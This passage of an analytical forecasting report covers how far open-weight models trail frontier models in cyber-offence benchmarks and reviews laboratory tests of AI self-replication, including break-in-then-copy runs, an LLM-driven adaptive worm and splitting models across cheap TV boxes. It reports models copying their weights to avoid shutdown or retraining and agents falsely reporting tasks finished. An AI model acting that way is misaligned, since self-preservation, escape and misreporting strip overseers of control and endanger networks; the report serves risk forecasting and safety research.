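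A full run on the network cost about $85 with either Opus model, nearly twice as much as with GLM-5.2 and about 70 times as much as with V4-Pro. On narrow tasks that both models in a pair solved every time, the average cost per task was $15.17 for Opus 4.6 against $6.12 for GLM-5.2, and $12.50 for Opus 4.5 against $0.28 for V4-Pro. These figures are calculated from the developers' advertised prices, but AISI ran the open-weight models through other providers, so actual costs may differ. For the price of one Opus run, an attacker could make about 70 attempts with V4-Pro, which would help a lot if the model failed by bad luck but very little if it always got stuck at the same step.

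AISI also notes that the simulated network had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so success there doesn't show that a model could break into a well-defended company. AISI made no special effort to get the best performance out of the open-weight models and thinks it probably underestimated them slightly. The results cover only hacking.

Other researchers got similar figures by different methods. Lyptus Research, a safety research firm, measured how long human experts needed for the hacking tasks that models solve half the time. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports that open-weight models trailed by about 5.7 months. Task length doubled in about the same time, so the best open-weight models could handle tasks about half as long as the best closed ones could. In October, Barry's *Open-weight AI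 models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* used an Epoch index built from hacking benchmarks and put the newer GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind.

### Why the estimates disagree

| Measure | Period or date | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch's general index | January 2023 to October 2025 | 3 months |
| Epoch's general index, generous rule | January to May 2026 | 4 months |
| Epoch's general index, strict rule | January to May 2026 | 6 months |
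| Nine public benchmarks | 2026 | 4 to 6 months |
| Eight private benchmarks | 2026 | 8 to 10 months |
| AISI's hacking tests | July 2026 | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch's hacking index | October 2026 | 6 to 7 months |

Much of the disagreement between estimates comes from using different kinds of benchmark. Epoch's strict figure of six months is at the top of the range for public benchmarks, as expected for an index that depends heavily on public results. Private benchmarks give longer lags because developers have had less chance to train for them. Real work is probably more like a private benchmark, since nobody can practise on it in advance, and the lag there could be even longer. This is a guess, based on closed developers having more paying customers and so more feedback from real use.

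AISI measured relatively short lags even though it wrote many of the test tasks itself. The most likely explanation is that Chinese developers have concentrated on coding, which carries over to hacking. CAISI's comparison of GLM-5.2's general and hacking abilities supports this explanation.

It is harder to tell whether the lag is shrinking. AISI found that the lag in hacking shrank between 2025 and mid-2026. Across the 17 benchmarks, the lag was shortest in January 2025, when DeepSeek released R1, and has grown since. Barry's October figure is at the upper end of AISI's July range, but the tests differ, so it isn't good evidence that the lag has started to widen again.

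Dborin (2026), in *Prediction*, showed how easily extrapolating the lag between open-weight and frontier models can mislead. Dborin, a founder of the AI company Doubleword, used the main index of the testing firm Artificial Analysis, on which the lag had been shrinking since the summer of 2024. Extending that trend to zero gave 3 December 2026 as the day open-weight models would catch up. Dborin didn't believe it, and repeated the exercise on 18 of the firm's benchmarks. Their average lag was flat at just under five months. The lag in coding had fallen from 15 months to one or two, while on most of the other benchmarks it had grown slightly. The predicted date has now passed, and open-weight models are still behind.

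### Frontier performance on consumer hardware

Even a short lag doesn't mean that frontier-level models can run on home computers. In August 2025, Venkat Somala and Luke Emberson of Epoch AI estimated that models small enough for consumer graphics cards, such as those in gaming computers, match frontier performance within a year. Epoch has listed no update to the estimate.

If the best open-weight models of any size take four to six months to catch up with the frontier, models small enough to run on a home gaming computer take at most another six to eight months. A capability that first appeared in April 2026 would then run on gaming computers by April 2027. But the estimate is well over a year old, and we can infer little from it about cheap devices such as TV boxes, which are much less powerful.

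### A forecast for Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a closed model with exceptional hacking ability, on 7 April 2026. The company gave access only to selected organisations, so they could find and repair flaws before attackers had anything similar. If AISI's figure of 4 to 7 months for the lag holds, an open-weight model should match Mythos Preview between 7 August and 7 November 2026. Anthropic expected other companies to need six to twelve months, according to Exame's *Chinesa Z.ai diz que novo modelo supera Claude Mythos 5* (2026), which means October 2026 at the earliest.

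Scoring the forecast requires deciding what counts as matching Mythos Preview, the first model to complete The Last Ones. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that Mythos Preview completed the network in 3 of 10 attempts and averaged 22 of the 32 steps, while the next best model, Opus 4.6, averaged 16. Shah (2026) reports in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* that a newer version completed the network in 6 of 10 attempts in May. The forecast concerns the April version.

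Kimi K3, which Moonshot launched in July, was the first serious candidate, and TechInformed confirms that Moonshot later released the weights as promised. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that, in joint testing by the British and American institutes, K3 completed the network once in ten attempts and reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2. By then, the best American models averaged step 28.5.

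If completing the network once is enough, K3 matched Mythos Preview in under four months, slightly before the forecast window opened. K3's one success against Mythos Preview's three is also weak evidence that K3 is worse, since a model that succeeds 30% of the time will succeed at most once in ten attempts about 15% of the time. But K3 averaged 17 steps, much closer to Opus 4.6's 16 than to Mythos Preview's 22. Opus 4.6 came out a little over five months before K3, so by average steps K3 had the usual lag and had not yet caught up with Mythos Preview.

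K3 was weaker still at building exploits, which are working attacks that use a software flaw. The institutes tested this with ExploitBench, a set of 41 recent flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. The Decoder reported that K3 scored 32%, while the leading American models averaged 76.2%. The leading models built the most severe kind of exploit, which lets an attacker run any code on the target, for an average of 20 of the 41 flaws, and K3 built none. The institutes called the assessment preliminary because the way K3 was hosted limited the tests they could run.

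GLM-5.3 came closer. Zhipu announced it on 14 August but held back the weights for two weeks because of its skill at finding and exploiting software flaws, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* notes that Zhipu then released the weights under a permissive licence. By Zhipu's own figures, reported in CNA's *China's Z.ai says new model nears Anthropic's Mythos 5 in cyber-defence tests*, GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% on CyberGym, a test of finding and confirming flaws. Mythos 5, the successor to Mythos Preview, scored 83.8%. On ExploitBench, GLM-5.3 scored 54.4% and Mythos 5 scored 78.0%. Depending on the test, a forecaster could therefore say that an open-weight model had caught up with Mythos 5 or that it was far behind.

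The strongest evidence that a freely downloadable model has matched Mythos Preview comes from Anthropic, which developed Mythos Preview. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) wrote on 29 September that models of similar capability had arrived. They named GLM-5.3, which can build complete exploits without human help, the ability that had set Mythos Preview apart. Anthropic competes with Zhipu, the developer of GLM-5.3, so it has some reason to stress the danger, but it also has a commercial reason not to say that a free model has caught up with its own. A later Epoch AI study supports the claim about exploits, reporting that in October GLM-5.3 turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks, at roughly $1,000 each, before users had received the fixes.

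Barry's estimate of six to seven months gives less support to the idea that GLM-5.3 matched Mythos Preview. The more natural reading counts back from GLM-5.3's release to January or February, when the frontier consisted of models such as Opus 4.6. That would mean GLM-5.3 had not quite reached Mythos Preview's level across hacking as a whole. Counting back from the article's publication in October gives mid-March to mid-April, about when Mythos Preview appeared.

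| What counts as matching Mythos Preview | Best evidence | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Completing the simulated network at least once | Kimi K3, 1 of 10 attempts | Yes, slightly before the window |
| Building complete exploits without human help | GLM-5.3, weights published around the end of August | Yes, within the window |
| Averaging 22 steps on the simulated network | Kimi K3, 17 steps | Not by K3 |
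| Equal hacking ability overall | GLM-5.3, 6 to 7 months behind the frontier | Probably not by GLM-5.3 |

The forecast did reasonably well. An open-weight model acquired the most worrying of Mythos Preview's abilities less than five months after the announcement, sooner than Anthropic had expected. On the broader criteria, the evidence is either missing or points against a match by the end of the window. A forecast that stated only "an open-weight model will match Mythos Preview by 7 November" would now be open to dispute, because it doesn't specify which abilities count.

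### Why an average lag is a poor guide to sudden jumps

AISI had warned against relying on its figure in this way. Its comparison covered closed models up to February 2026, and it said the result did not predict whether open-weight models would repeat the jumps that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April.

A little arithmetic shows the difficulty. Suppose the closed frontier is *d* points ahead on some index and open-weight models improve by *g* points a month. They will reach today's frontier in *d*/*g* months. If closed models improve at the same steady pace, the lag stays constant, and last year's average is a good forecast. Now suppose a new closed model is suddenly *J* points better than its predecessor. If open-weight developers carry on at their old pace, they need

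(*d* + *J*) / *g* months.

If the frontier leads open-weight models by 6 points and progress is 1 point a month (all figures here are invented), open-weight models need 6 months to reach the frontier's current level. A 5-point jump at the frontier raises that to 11 months. But if the jump came from a training method that others can quickly discover or imitate, open-weight models may make the same jump about 6 months later. The average lag is the same in both cases, so a forecaster can't use it to determine which to expect.

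Open-weight models also improve in jumps. On ExploitBench, GLM-5.2 scored 24% in June and GLM-5.3 scored 54% in August. Testers at the two institutes produced GLM-5.2's score and Zhipu produced GLM-5.3's, so some of the difference may come from how they ran the test. Still, CNA reports that Zhipu built both models on the same base and got the improvement from further training on longer and more varied practice tasks. A forecaster who had extended the slow rise from GLM-5.2 to Kimi K3 would have expected the August result much later. When a capability responds this well to extra training, how soon open-weight models gain it depends less on the average lag than on when an open-weight developer decides to train for it.

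## Laboratory tests of whether AI systems can copy themselves

By 2026, several open-weight models had copied themselves to other machines in laboratory tests, but the researchers had either given the models access to those machines or made the machines easy to break into. Each result's implications for a forecast depend on how much help the team gave its agents, which varied widely.

### The stages of self-replication

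AISI's *RepliBench*, a set of tests from 2025, divides self-replication into four abilities. An agent has to obtain the model's weights, obtain the money or computing power for more copies, get a copy running on a new machine, and persist there, keeping its access and staying out of human control for a long time. AISI tested the abilities separately, with 20 families of tasks and simulated outside services such as payment companies.

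AISI tested seven frontier models. The best, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored above 50% on 15 of the 20 families, and on 9 of the 20 when AISI counted only the hardest version of each. The score is the chance that at least one of ten attempts succeeds, which is a lenient measure. If the attempts are independent, a model with a 6.7% chance of success on each attempt scores 50%, because 1 − (1 − 0.067)<sup>10</sup> ≈ 0.5.

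The models were good at renting computers through providers' websites and sending cryptocurrency, and they persuaded some simulated people to give them money. All of them failed a simulated version of the identity check that financial companies run on new customers. They also struggled to get model weights past realistic security and to set up a lasting copy from scratch.

According to AISI, a model that can't do all the tasks probably can't replicate, but a model that passes every one might still fail at the whole sequence. Part of the reason is that the chances of success at each stage multiply. An agent with a 6.7% chance at each of the four stages has a chance of 0.067<sup>4</sup>, about 1 in 50,000, of completing them all in one go. If it gets ten tries at every stage, its chance of passing each one rises to about 50%, and its chance of completing all four to 0.5<sup>4</sup>, or about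 6%. How many tries a real agent would get depends largely on whether a failed try alerts somebody. The stages also affect one another. In an unbroken run, the agent has to remember what it found out earlier, and a mistake that does no harm at one stage can ruin the next.

The negative conclusion assumes that an agent must obtain its weights and open a bank account, two obstacles that stopped the models in 2025. An agent built on an open-weight model already has its weights, and one that runs on hijacked machines needs no bank account. The scores may also understate what the models could do, because AISI saw some of them report tasks as finished without having done anything, notice that they were in a simulation and refuse to go on, or skip the parts that seemed unethical.

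### Copying to a machine with the login supplied

Xudong Pan's group at Fudan University in Shanghai tested the whole copying sequence. In its first study, from December 2024, Meta's Llama-3.1-70B copied itself in five of ten trials and Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B in nine of ten, according to eWeek's *AI Goes Rogue*. Pan, Dai and colleagues' larger follow-up from March 2025, *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention*, covered 32 systems, each an open-weight model connected to the same command-line tools.

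The researchers told each system to copy itself into a second container, a sealed-off environment that behaves like a separate computer, and gave it the login details for obtaining one. The system could read the folder containing its weights and program files. The researchers gave it no list of steps and deliberately left some necessary software off the list of requirements, so it had to work out what was missing. A trial counted as a success if the copied model and its agent program were both running and answered a greeting.

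Eleven of the 32 systems succeeded at least once in ten trials. The systems built on Mistral Large and Qwen2.5-32B succeeded in seven of ten, and one built on Qwen2.5-14B, which is small enough to run on an ordinary PC, succeeded in three. Ten trials are too few to separate the eleven reliably from the rest. A system that succeeds 5% of the time has a 40% chance of at least one success in ten trials, while a system that succeeds 26% of the time has a 5% chance of none.

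These results surprised people partly because OpenAI and Google DeepMind had tested stronger models on related tasks, and those models had failed most of them. Pan and colleagues think the companies' tests didn't bring out everything the models could do. The Fudan agent program made the model write down what it still lacked and plan three steps ahead before each action. The paper describes this program as generic, but Fudan University's website for the project, *Breaking the Wall of AI Self-Replication*, describes it as optimised to bring out as much ability as possible. If the website is right, the result of 11 of 32 is closer to what a skilled person could get from these models than to what a casual user would.

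*Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, which covers systems available up to mid-2025, rates the evidence for autonomous replication as "speculative" because the results of RepliBench and the Fudan study conflict. Both results can be true of the same model, since the models in RepliBench failed mainly at passing identity checks, copying guarded weights and setting up lasting deployments, and the Fudan set-up required none of these.

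Pan has since made the task harder. In experiments he described in 2026, models given only a little prompting broke into remote computers and copied themselves there to gain resources.

Some tests use a much weaker definition of copying. *SOCK* (Raizada, Chavarria and colleagues, 2025) tested eight models on five tasks, and the models completed 26 of the 40 model-task combinations, or 65%. The tasks were to duplicate the agent's code in the same folder, start a new process, keep a process running in the background, schedule a program to restart at intervals, and copy the code to a neighbouring container. None required moving a model's weights, so a "copy" would still depend on the original model being available somewhere.

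Raizada and colleagues grade replication and persistence on scales from 0 to 5, and the models reached level 2 on both. The hardest tasks in the suite are at level 2, so the result doesn't show that level 2 is their limit. Three of the eight models, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GLM-4.5, passed all five tasks. SOCK's overall score is even less useful to a forecaster because it rewards speed, stealth and economy as well as success. Gemini 2.5 Pro came last despite passing every task, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet tied for first after passing two.

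### Breaking in before copying

In both the Fudan study of 2025 and SOCK, the agent already had permission to use the machine it copied itself to. Palisade Research, an AI safety organisation, tested an agent without that permission in *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026). The researchers gave the agent the address of a second machine and told it to break in, take the login details it found there, and install a working copy of a model. They believe theirs is the first test to combine a break-in with a full copy of a system's own weights.

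The second machine ran a website built for the experiment, with one fairly simple flaw and no additional defences. A run succeeded if the newly installed model answered requests. The rates below exclude runs in which the agent refused the task.

| Model | Runs | Refusals | Working copies | Success rate without refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | 36 | 0 | 2 | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 43 | 6 | 6 | 16% |
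| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 40 | 4 | 29 | 81% |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | 50 | 3 | 0 | 0% |
| GPT-5.1 (November 2025) | 127 | 42 | 0 | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 (March 2026) | 82 | 46 | 12 | 33% |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 124 | 77 | 9 | 19% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | 26 | 1 | 0 | 0% |
| Qwen3.6-35B | 31 | 0 | 4 | 13% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 59 | 11 | 16 | 33% |

Only the Qwen models copied themselves. The Claude and GPT models are closed, so Air and colleagues had them install the weights of Qwen3.5-122B instead. The rise from 6% to 81% in nine months therefore measures how well Anthropic's models could hack a machine and set up another company's model on it.

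The rise from Opus 4 to Opus 4.6 is too large to be luck. With about 36 runs each, the 95% confidence intervals are roughly 2% to 18% for Opus 4 and 65% to 90% for Opus 4.6. Hardly any of the rise came from better hacking, because Opus 4 already broke in every time.

| Stage reached, excluding refusals | Opus 4 | Opus 4.5 | Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full control of the target | 36 of 36 | 37 of 37 | 35 of 36 |
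| Weights copied | 8 of 36 | 32 of 37 | 35 of 36 |
| Model started | 4 of 36 | 26 of 37 | 34 of 36 |
| Model answering requests | 2 of 36 | 6 of 37 | 29 of 36 |

The improvement was in the steps after the break-in, such as moving a very large file and getting complicated software to run. These are ordinary system administration tasks, and developers have strong commercial reasons to keep making AI systems better at them. A forecaster who watches only hacking benchmarks would miss this improvement.

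The table also isn't quite a fair comparison of the small Qwen3.6-27B with GPT-5.4, though the two appear about equal and Air and colleagues present them that way. Qwen3.6-27B had a smaller model to copy, and in the Qwen runs a second agent with an empty memory took over the installation, while GPT-5.4 did everything in one session. The handover also caused problems. In most of the runs in which Qwen3.5-122B gained full control of the target, the second agent either never started or never found the model's files. When the agents obeyed their instructions but the run failed after the second agent had started, it was usually because the agent ran out of working memory or the transfer took too long.

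Air and colleagues also tested whether a copy could make further copies. They saved the machines on which Qwen3.5-122B had succeeded and had the copies attack new targets with different flaws. The second step succeeded in 9% of runs and the third in 6%, again without refusals. Since the first step succeeded in 19% of runs, the chance of completing all three steps with no retries is about 1 in 1,000, though copies that can keep trying would do much better.

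In a separate demonstration, the researchers started Qwen3.6-27B once on a rented machine in Canada. It copied itself to machines in the United States, Finland and India in turn, exploiting a different flaw each time. The chain took 2 hours and 41 minutes with no human help, though each machine already held the address of the next target. The demonstration shows that such a chain is possible, but a single run is not enough to estimate a success rate.

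### A worm that devises its own attacks

A month later, a team around Nicolas Papernot at the University of Toronto ran a test closer to an outbreak. *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (Guan, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) describes a worm directed by an open-weight model that runs on a single graphics processor (GPU), the kind of chip that AI models need. An ordinary worm carries a fixed set of attacks and stops spreading once owners fix the flaws it exploits. The Toronto worm examined each machine, devised an attack for it, and tried something else if the attack failed.

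The researchers released it 15 times in a sealed network of 33 simulated machines, including Linux servers, Windows computers and smart devices, and left it alone for seven days each time. On average it correctly identified 31.3 vulnerabilities, gained high-level access to 23.1 machines (70% of the network) and copied itself to 20.4 (62%). Guan and colleagues give the share of machines accessed as 73.8%, but this matches 23.1 divided by the 31.3 vulnerabilities, not by the 33 machines. The longest line of descent reached seven generations, and the average was about five.

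Only some of these copies contained a model. When the worm took over a machine with a suitable GPU, it installed the model there. On weaker machines it installed only the agent program, which sent queries to a model on a GPU machine that the worm had already taken over. The count would be lower than 20.4 if only copies with their own weights were included.

In some runs the worm read published security warnings and used them to exploit three vulnerabilities that became public only after the model's training ended. Organisations take weeks or months to install a security fix, which would give such a worm time to exploit the vulnerability.

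Guan and colleagues attribute the result largely to their agent program, which supplies technical knowledge when the model needs it. Earlier researchers had dismissed models of this size as too weak for such attacks, but the Toronto team argues that they reason well enough and lack technical knowledge. If this is correct, tests with a general-purpose agent program, such as Palisade's, give a lower bound on what the same model could do when used by experts. It would also mean that an old model can become more dangerous without retraining.

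The worm had advantages that it wouldn't have elsewhere. Lidovky.cz's *Virus, který přemýšlí* points out that every target had at least one vulnerability and no security software protected the machines. The article also notes that the worm was extremely slow, taking days to reach half the network. The researchers deliberately gave the worm no means of hiding, but a criminal probably would.

### Easy targets and a 119-gigabyte file

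The usual objection to all these tests is that the researchers made the targets easy, and Air and colleagues accept much of it. Their websites lacked the filters, rate limits and intrusion detection that a real company would have, and real websites rarely store the login details for the whole machine where a visitor could get at them. They also didn't test the earlier step of finding machines on the internet that have a large enough GPU and that current models can break into. Few machines have such a GPU, and Air and colleagues think this step would be the main bottleneck outside the laboratory.

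The other difficulty is size. The files for Qwen3.5-122B total about 119 gigabytes. Copying them in an hour requires a steady 260 megabits a second, which is normal in a data centre but easy to notice on a monitored office network. The transfer would take 13 hours on a home connection that uploads at 20 megabits a second. Watkins, one of the outside experts consulted by Live Science, said that copying a full language model is nothing like copying a small worm, and that the resources required currently rule it out for anything as powerful as Mythos. Watkins expects criminals to use AI agents to speed up familiar attacks instead.

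Air and colleagues reply that a large transfer is less conspicuous on machines with powerful GPUs, the ones worth copying to, because their owners routinely move models of this size. Each copy took 30 to 60 minutes to set up, whereas companies take a median of 10 days to detect an intrusion. But that median covers all kinds of intrusions, many of them much less conspicuous than a 119-gigabyte transfer, so it probably overstates how long defenders would take to notice one.

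More importantly, they reply that the trend matters more than the present level. Success rates rose steeply within a year, open-weight models are following, and the hardware required is shrinking. Qwen3.6-27B copies itself using one GPU and succeeds more often than its larger relative, which needs two. CBS News reported that Anthropic's October 2026 study also treats end-to-end replication as something stronger models can already do.

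This reply to the objections is convincing for copying and installation, where the tests show the improvement directly. It can't settle whether models could break into better-defended machines, because the break-in tested was so easy that Opus 4 already succeeded every time, leaving no room to measure improvement. Evidence about harder break-ins has to come from other sources, such as AISI's simulated company network, though that had no active defenders either. Better models also don't increase the number of GPUs on the internet, so a forecaster needs separate estimates of how many suitable machines there are and how small a capable model can get.

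If open-weight models trail closed models by four to seven months on this task, as AISI found for hacking, a rough guess from the trend is that one of them should have matched Opus 4.6's 81% between June and September 2026. The open-weight model closest to Opus 4.6 in that period was GLM-5.2, whose file is more than eight times the size of Qwen3.5-122B's. GLM-5.2 might well install a Qwen model as reliably as Opus 4.6 did and still find few machines that could hold a copy of itself.

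Better tests will not remove all of this doubt. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control* points out that responsible researchers may never be able to run fully realistic tests of the most dangerous abilities. For example, they cannot release a self-replicating system on the internet to see how far it spreads.

### Ability and inclination

Air and colleagues distinguish whether a system could copy itself if it tried from whether it would try, two questions that news reports tend to conflate. The main tests by AISI, Fudan, SOCK, Palisade and the Toronto team all measure ability. In each test, a person gave the agent a task that amounted to copying itself or completing some part of that process, and the researchers recorded how far it got.

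This is why Palisade could reasonably leave out the refusals. A model's ability can be measured only in the runs where it attempts the task. With the refusals included, the rate falls from 33% to 15% for GPT-5.4 and from 19% to 7% for Qwen3.5-122B. The lower rates are closer to what a person would get from a plain request, but the refusals offer little protection. Qwen3.5-122B refused 62% of the time at the first step of the chain, never at the second and 78% of the time at the third. Rewording the task could get around its refusals, and anyone who has the weights can train it not to refuse.

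Evidence about whether models are inclined to copy themselves comes from experiments in which nobody asks them to. Pan and colleagues asked one model, Qwen2.5-72B, to read a notice about a system upgrade and to keep the system running throughout. According to the notice, the old version would shut down permanently, and the model copied itself to another server. The setup encouraged this. The instruction to keep the system running gave the model a reason to copy itself, and the notice introduced the idea by citing the risk of self-replication as grounds for the upgrade.

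Air and colleagues cite several similar findings. In a 2025 study by Zhang and colleagues, more than half of the models tested tried to replicate when they were managing a cluster of computers under pressure. In a 2024 study by Greenblatt and colleagues, Claude 3 Opus copied out its own weights in 35% to 80% of trials after training on documents which indicated that its developer would retrain it to comply with harmful requests, compared with 0.5% in the control condition. The rate for a single model can therefore vary widely with the situation, so a reported rate means little without a description of the test conditions.

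Even when an AI agent copies itself without being told to, the reason can be hard to determine. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) describes two tests of unprompted copying. In one, the agent must balance a changing load of requests to a model, and starting more copies is a normal way to do that. In the other, an automatic process periodically scales down the running services to free up resources. An agent that copies itself in the second test may be protecting itself, or it may just be keeping a service available, as a competent administrator would. Its actions alone might not show which.

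AISI saw no spontaneous attempts at self-replication in its evaluations, even though the measured ability rose from 5% to 60% between 2023 and 2025. This is some reassurance that agents won't copy themselves on their own initiative, at least for the models and situations AISI tested. Air and colleagues expect agents to become more inclined to do so as developers train them for longer and more independent work, since an agent that stays running and controls more resources is more likely to finish a long task. This argument is theoretical, and the tests so far neither confirm nor refute it.

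A person who wants to start an outbreak doesn't need a model that is inclined to copy itself. In The Standard's *Why AI makes computer worms harder to stop*, Papernot said of the Toronto worm that the agent can replicate once it is running, but a human launches it. A forecaster can therefore assess the risk of deliberate release by combining the measured ability to replicate with an estimate of how many people would try. The same measurements give only an upper limit on the risk that a system escapes on its own, and the chance that it would try is still largely unknown.

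## Estimating when small models could spread on their own

Cheap household gadgets are among the easiest machines on the internet to break into, but the models that do best in replication tests are far too large to run on them. When AI systems could spread through such devices therefore depends on how fast small models improve. Anthropic's Frontier Red Team, which studies dangerous abilities in AI models, expected small models to be capable of autonomous replication by about the end of 2026 if they kept improving at their historical rate (*AI Models May Be Capable of Self-Replicating Without Access to a Datacenter*, 12 October 2026).

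The study followed a warning from Amodei in September about an AI-run botnet. According to Global News' *Rogue AI models could self-replicate in your smart ovens or TVs*, security experts had objected that models would be too big to move efficiently and could not gather enough computing power to operate independently. The October experiments were an early attempt to show how a system might get round both problems.

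### What the experiments covered

The team divided replication into five steps, which the Czech news site Centrum.cz lists. A model finds a target on the network, gains the ability to run code there, transfers its weights and supporting software, starts the copy on the new device, and repeats the process from there. No experiment took a small model through all five steps on real devices.

To test cheap hardware, the researchers bought 15 off-brand Android TV boxes for about $55 each, with 1 to 4 gigabytes of memory apiece. Google's Gemma 4 26B has 26 billion weights, which take up 13 gigabytes even when compressed to half a byte each. No single box could hold the model, so the researchers split it across all 15. It produced 0.39 tokens a second, or about 34,000 a day. The Geek's *Anthropic использовала подход Яндекса для изучения угроз распространения ИИ* reports that Anthropic cited Petals,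 an earlier project that ran large language models in pieces on computers connected over the internet.

Another experiment tested whether a small model could get itself running on unfamiliar hardware. Alibaba's Qwen3.5-9B, which has about 9 billion weights, managed this on eight of nine hardware types. These included Jetson Nanos (small computers for robotics projects), Macs and machines with an RTX 4090, a high-end gaming card, according to TechRadar's *AI model ‘self-replication’ is only months away, Anthropic says*. Most of these are much more powerful than a TV box, so the result is better evidence that the model can adapt to different hardware than that it can run on the cheapest devices.

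The model also got better at setting itself up when each generation left notes for the next on what it had learned. Its success rate rose from 45% to between 61% and 84% without retraining. A test of a single fresh copy may therefore underestimate what a spreading population could do after a few generations.

Only the last experiment covered the full cycle, and the small models did not complete it. GLM-5.2 was the only open-weight model in the study that did, reaching all eight software-emulated Android devices on a network in four of five trials. With so few trials, its true success rate could be anywhere from about 28% to 99%. The Korea Times' *AI models may soon self-replicate across smart-home devices, Anthropic warns* adds that stronger models, presumably closed ones, also succeeded.

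| Experiment | Model | Result | What the test left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running on cheap devices | Gemma 4 26B | 0.39 tokens a second on 15 real TV boxes | Breaking in and spreading |
| Setting up on unfamiliar hardware | Qwen3.5-9B | 8 of 9 hardware types | The rest of the cycle |
| Full cycle | GLM-5.2 | All 8 devices in 4 of 5 trials | Real devices, locked entry points, and copying GLM-5.2 itself |

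### From a threshold to a date

Anthropic used a trend line to estimate when a small model would reach GLM-5.2's level, according to Freedom Bunker's *Anthropic Issues Warning Over Self-Replicating AI* (2026), an article hostile to the company. Using GLM-5.2 as the threshold assumes that an equally capable small model could do what GLM-5.2 did.

It makes sense to extrapolate a broad measure of ability, which rises more evenly than small models' success at the full cycle. If a model has the same chance of success at each of five steps, a 60% chance per step gives a 0.6<sup>5</sup>, or 8%, chance of completing the cycle. At 80% per step the chance is 33%, and at 95% it is 77%. Steady progress on the steps therefore produces almost no completed cycles for a long time and then a great many, so a forecaster who watched only completed cycles would get very little warning.

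Suppose that small models score *s* on such a measure today, that they gain *g* points a month, and that the threshold is *c*. They reach it in

(*c* − *s*) / *g* months.

In an invented example, a small model scores 46 in early October and gains 2 points a month, so it would reach a replication threshold of 52 in three months, around the end of the year. If it gains only 1.5 points a month and the true threshold is 54, it would take more than five months, until mid-March. Neither error would be surprising, because small models improve unevenly and a general score is an imperfect guide to whether a model can replicate.

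GLM-5.2's level could also be the wrong threshold. The weakest model able to complete the cycle may be anywhere between GLM-5.2 and the best model that failed. If it is much weaker than GLM-5.2, small models will be able to complete the cycle sooner than the trend line suggests. But GLM-5.2 ran on a fast server throughout. A small model spread over TV boxes would have to do the same work at 0.39 tokens a second with little memory for its plans, so it might need to be more capable than GLM-5.2 to do as well.

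Two rough calculations can check the date against other evidence. The first uses Epoch AI's 2025 estimate that models small enough to run on a gaming card match frontier models within a year. Compressed models of up to 30 billion weights, the size Anthropic studied, fit on such a card. CAISI rated GLM-5.2 equal to a frontier model from December 2025 in overall ability and to one from February 2026 in hacking. Adding the small models' lag to those dates gives the following estimates.

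| Lag of small models behind the frontier | Date by overall ability | Date by hacking ability |
|---|---|---|
| 9 months | September 2026 | November 2026 |
| 12 months | December 2026 | February 2027 |
| 18 months | June 2027 | August 2027 |

Using a 12-month lag and the measure of overall ability gives the same date as Anthropic's. Hacking ability is arguably the more relevant measure, and it gives a date two months later. The true lag may also be longer than 12 months, because open-weight models tend to do worse on tests their developers haven't seen.

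The second calculation uses how fast the model size needed for a given ability shrinks. In March 2026, *We installed Alibaba’s 9-billion-parameter qwen3.5-9b AI on a USB hard drive* (Buntz, 2026) listed benchmark scores on which Qwen3.5-9B beat OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B, a model with 12 times as many weights. On graduate-level science questions, for example, it scored 81.7 against 80.1. OpenAI had released its model in August 2025, so the twelvefold reduction took about seven months. GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, has 744 billion weights, 25 times as many as a 30-billion-weight model. At the same pace, a 30-billion-weight model would match GLM-5.2 nine months after its release, in March 2027, and a model the size of Qwen3.5-9B would do so in about June 2027.

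This second estimate uses only one pair of models and public benchmarks that have little to do with replication. It also overstates the small model's relative strength, because gpt-oss-120B uses only about 5 billion of its weights for each token and so is weaker than its size suggests. But together the calculations make Anthropic's date look like the early end of a plausible range that runs to mid-2027.

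### From emulated devices to real ones

A small model that reaches the threshold on time will only have matched a result from an emulated network with its entry points left open. Anthropic called that result an "upper bound on real-world success". Whether it carries over to real homes depends on the step.

The simplified break-in is realistic for some devices. Centrum.cz points out that some boxes in the Kimwolf botnet left the factory with the same unprotected opening that the researchers gave their emulated devices, so an attacker can skip the hard part of hacking them. Standard Android keeps that opening closed by default and asks the owner to approve connections, so the result is weak evidence about certified devices or well-kept networks. Bailey said in Engadget that even misbehaving agents will struggle against hardened devices.

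Installation is a bigger obstacle. GLM-5.2 put Llama 3.1 8B on each emulated device. Compressed to half a byte per weight, that model takes up 4 gigabytes, which is all the memory the best real boxes have and several times what the worst have. A replicator on real boxes would have to use a much smaller and less capable model or split a larger one among many devices. The researchers ran a split model on their 15 boxes, but the full-cycle test didn't require an AI system to arrange the split.

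In a botnet, the 15 boxes running a split model would also be in different homes rather than one laboratory, so each token would have to travel between them over the internet. If the model consists of 15 consecutive slices and each transfer adds a twentieth of a second, a token takes 3.3 seconds instead of 2.6, which is tolerable because the boxes are already slow. Reliability is a bigger problem, because if each box is switched on and connected 95% of the time, all 15 are available together only 46% of the time. Spare boxes would solve this but leave fewer boxes for other copies of the model.

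Large transfers could expose a replicator on a company's network. They would probably be less noticeable on a home network, because hardly anyone monitors one and a small model's file is only a few gigabytes, about the size of a film. An internet provider could still notice a pattern across many customers.

### Set-up times and growth

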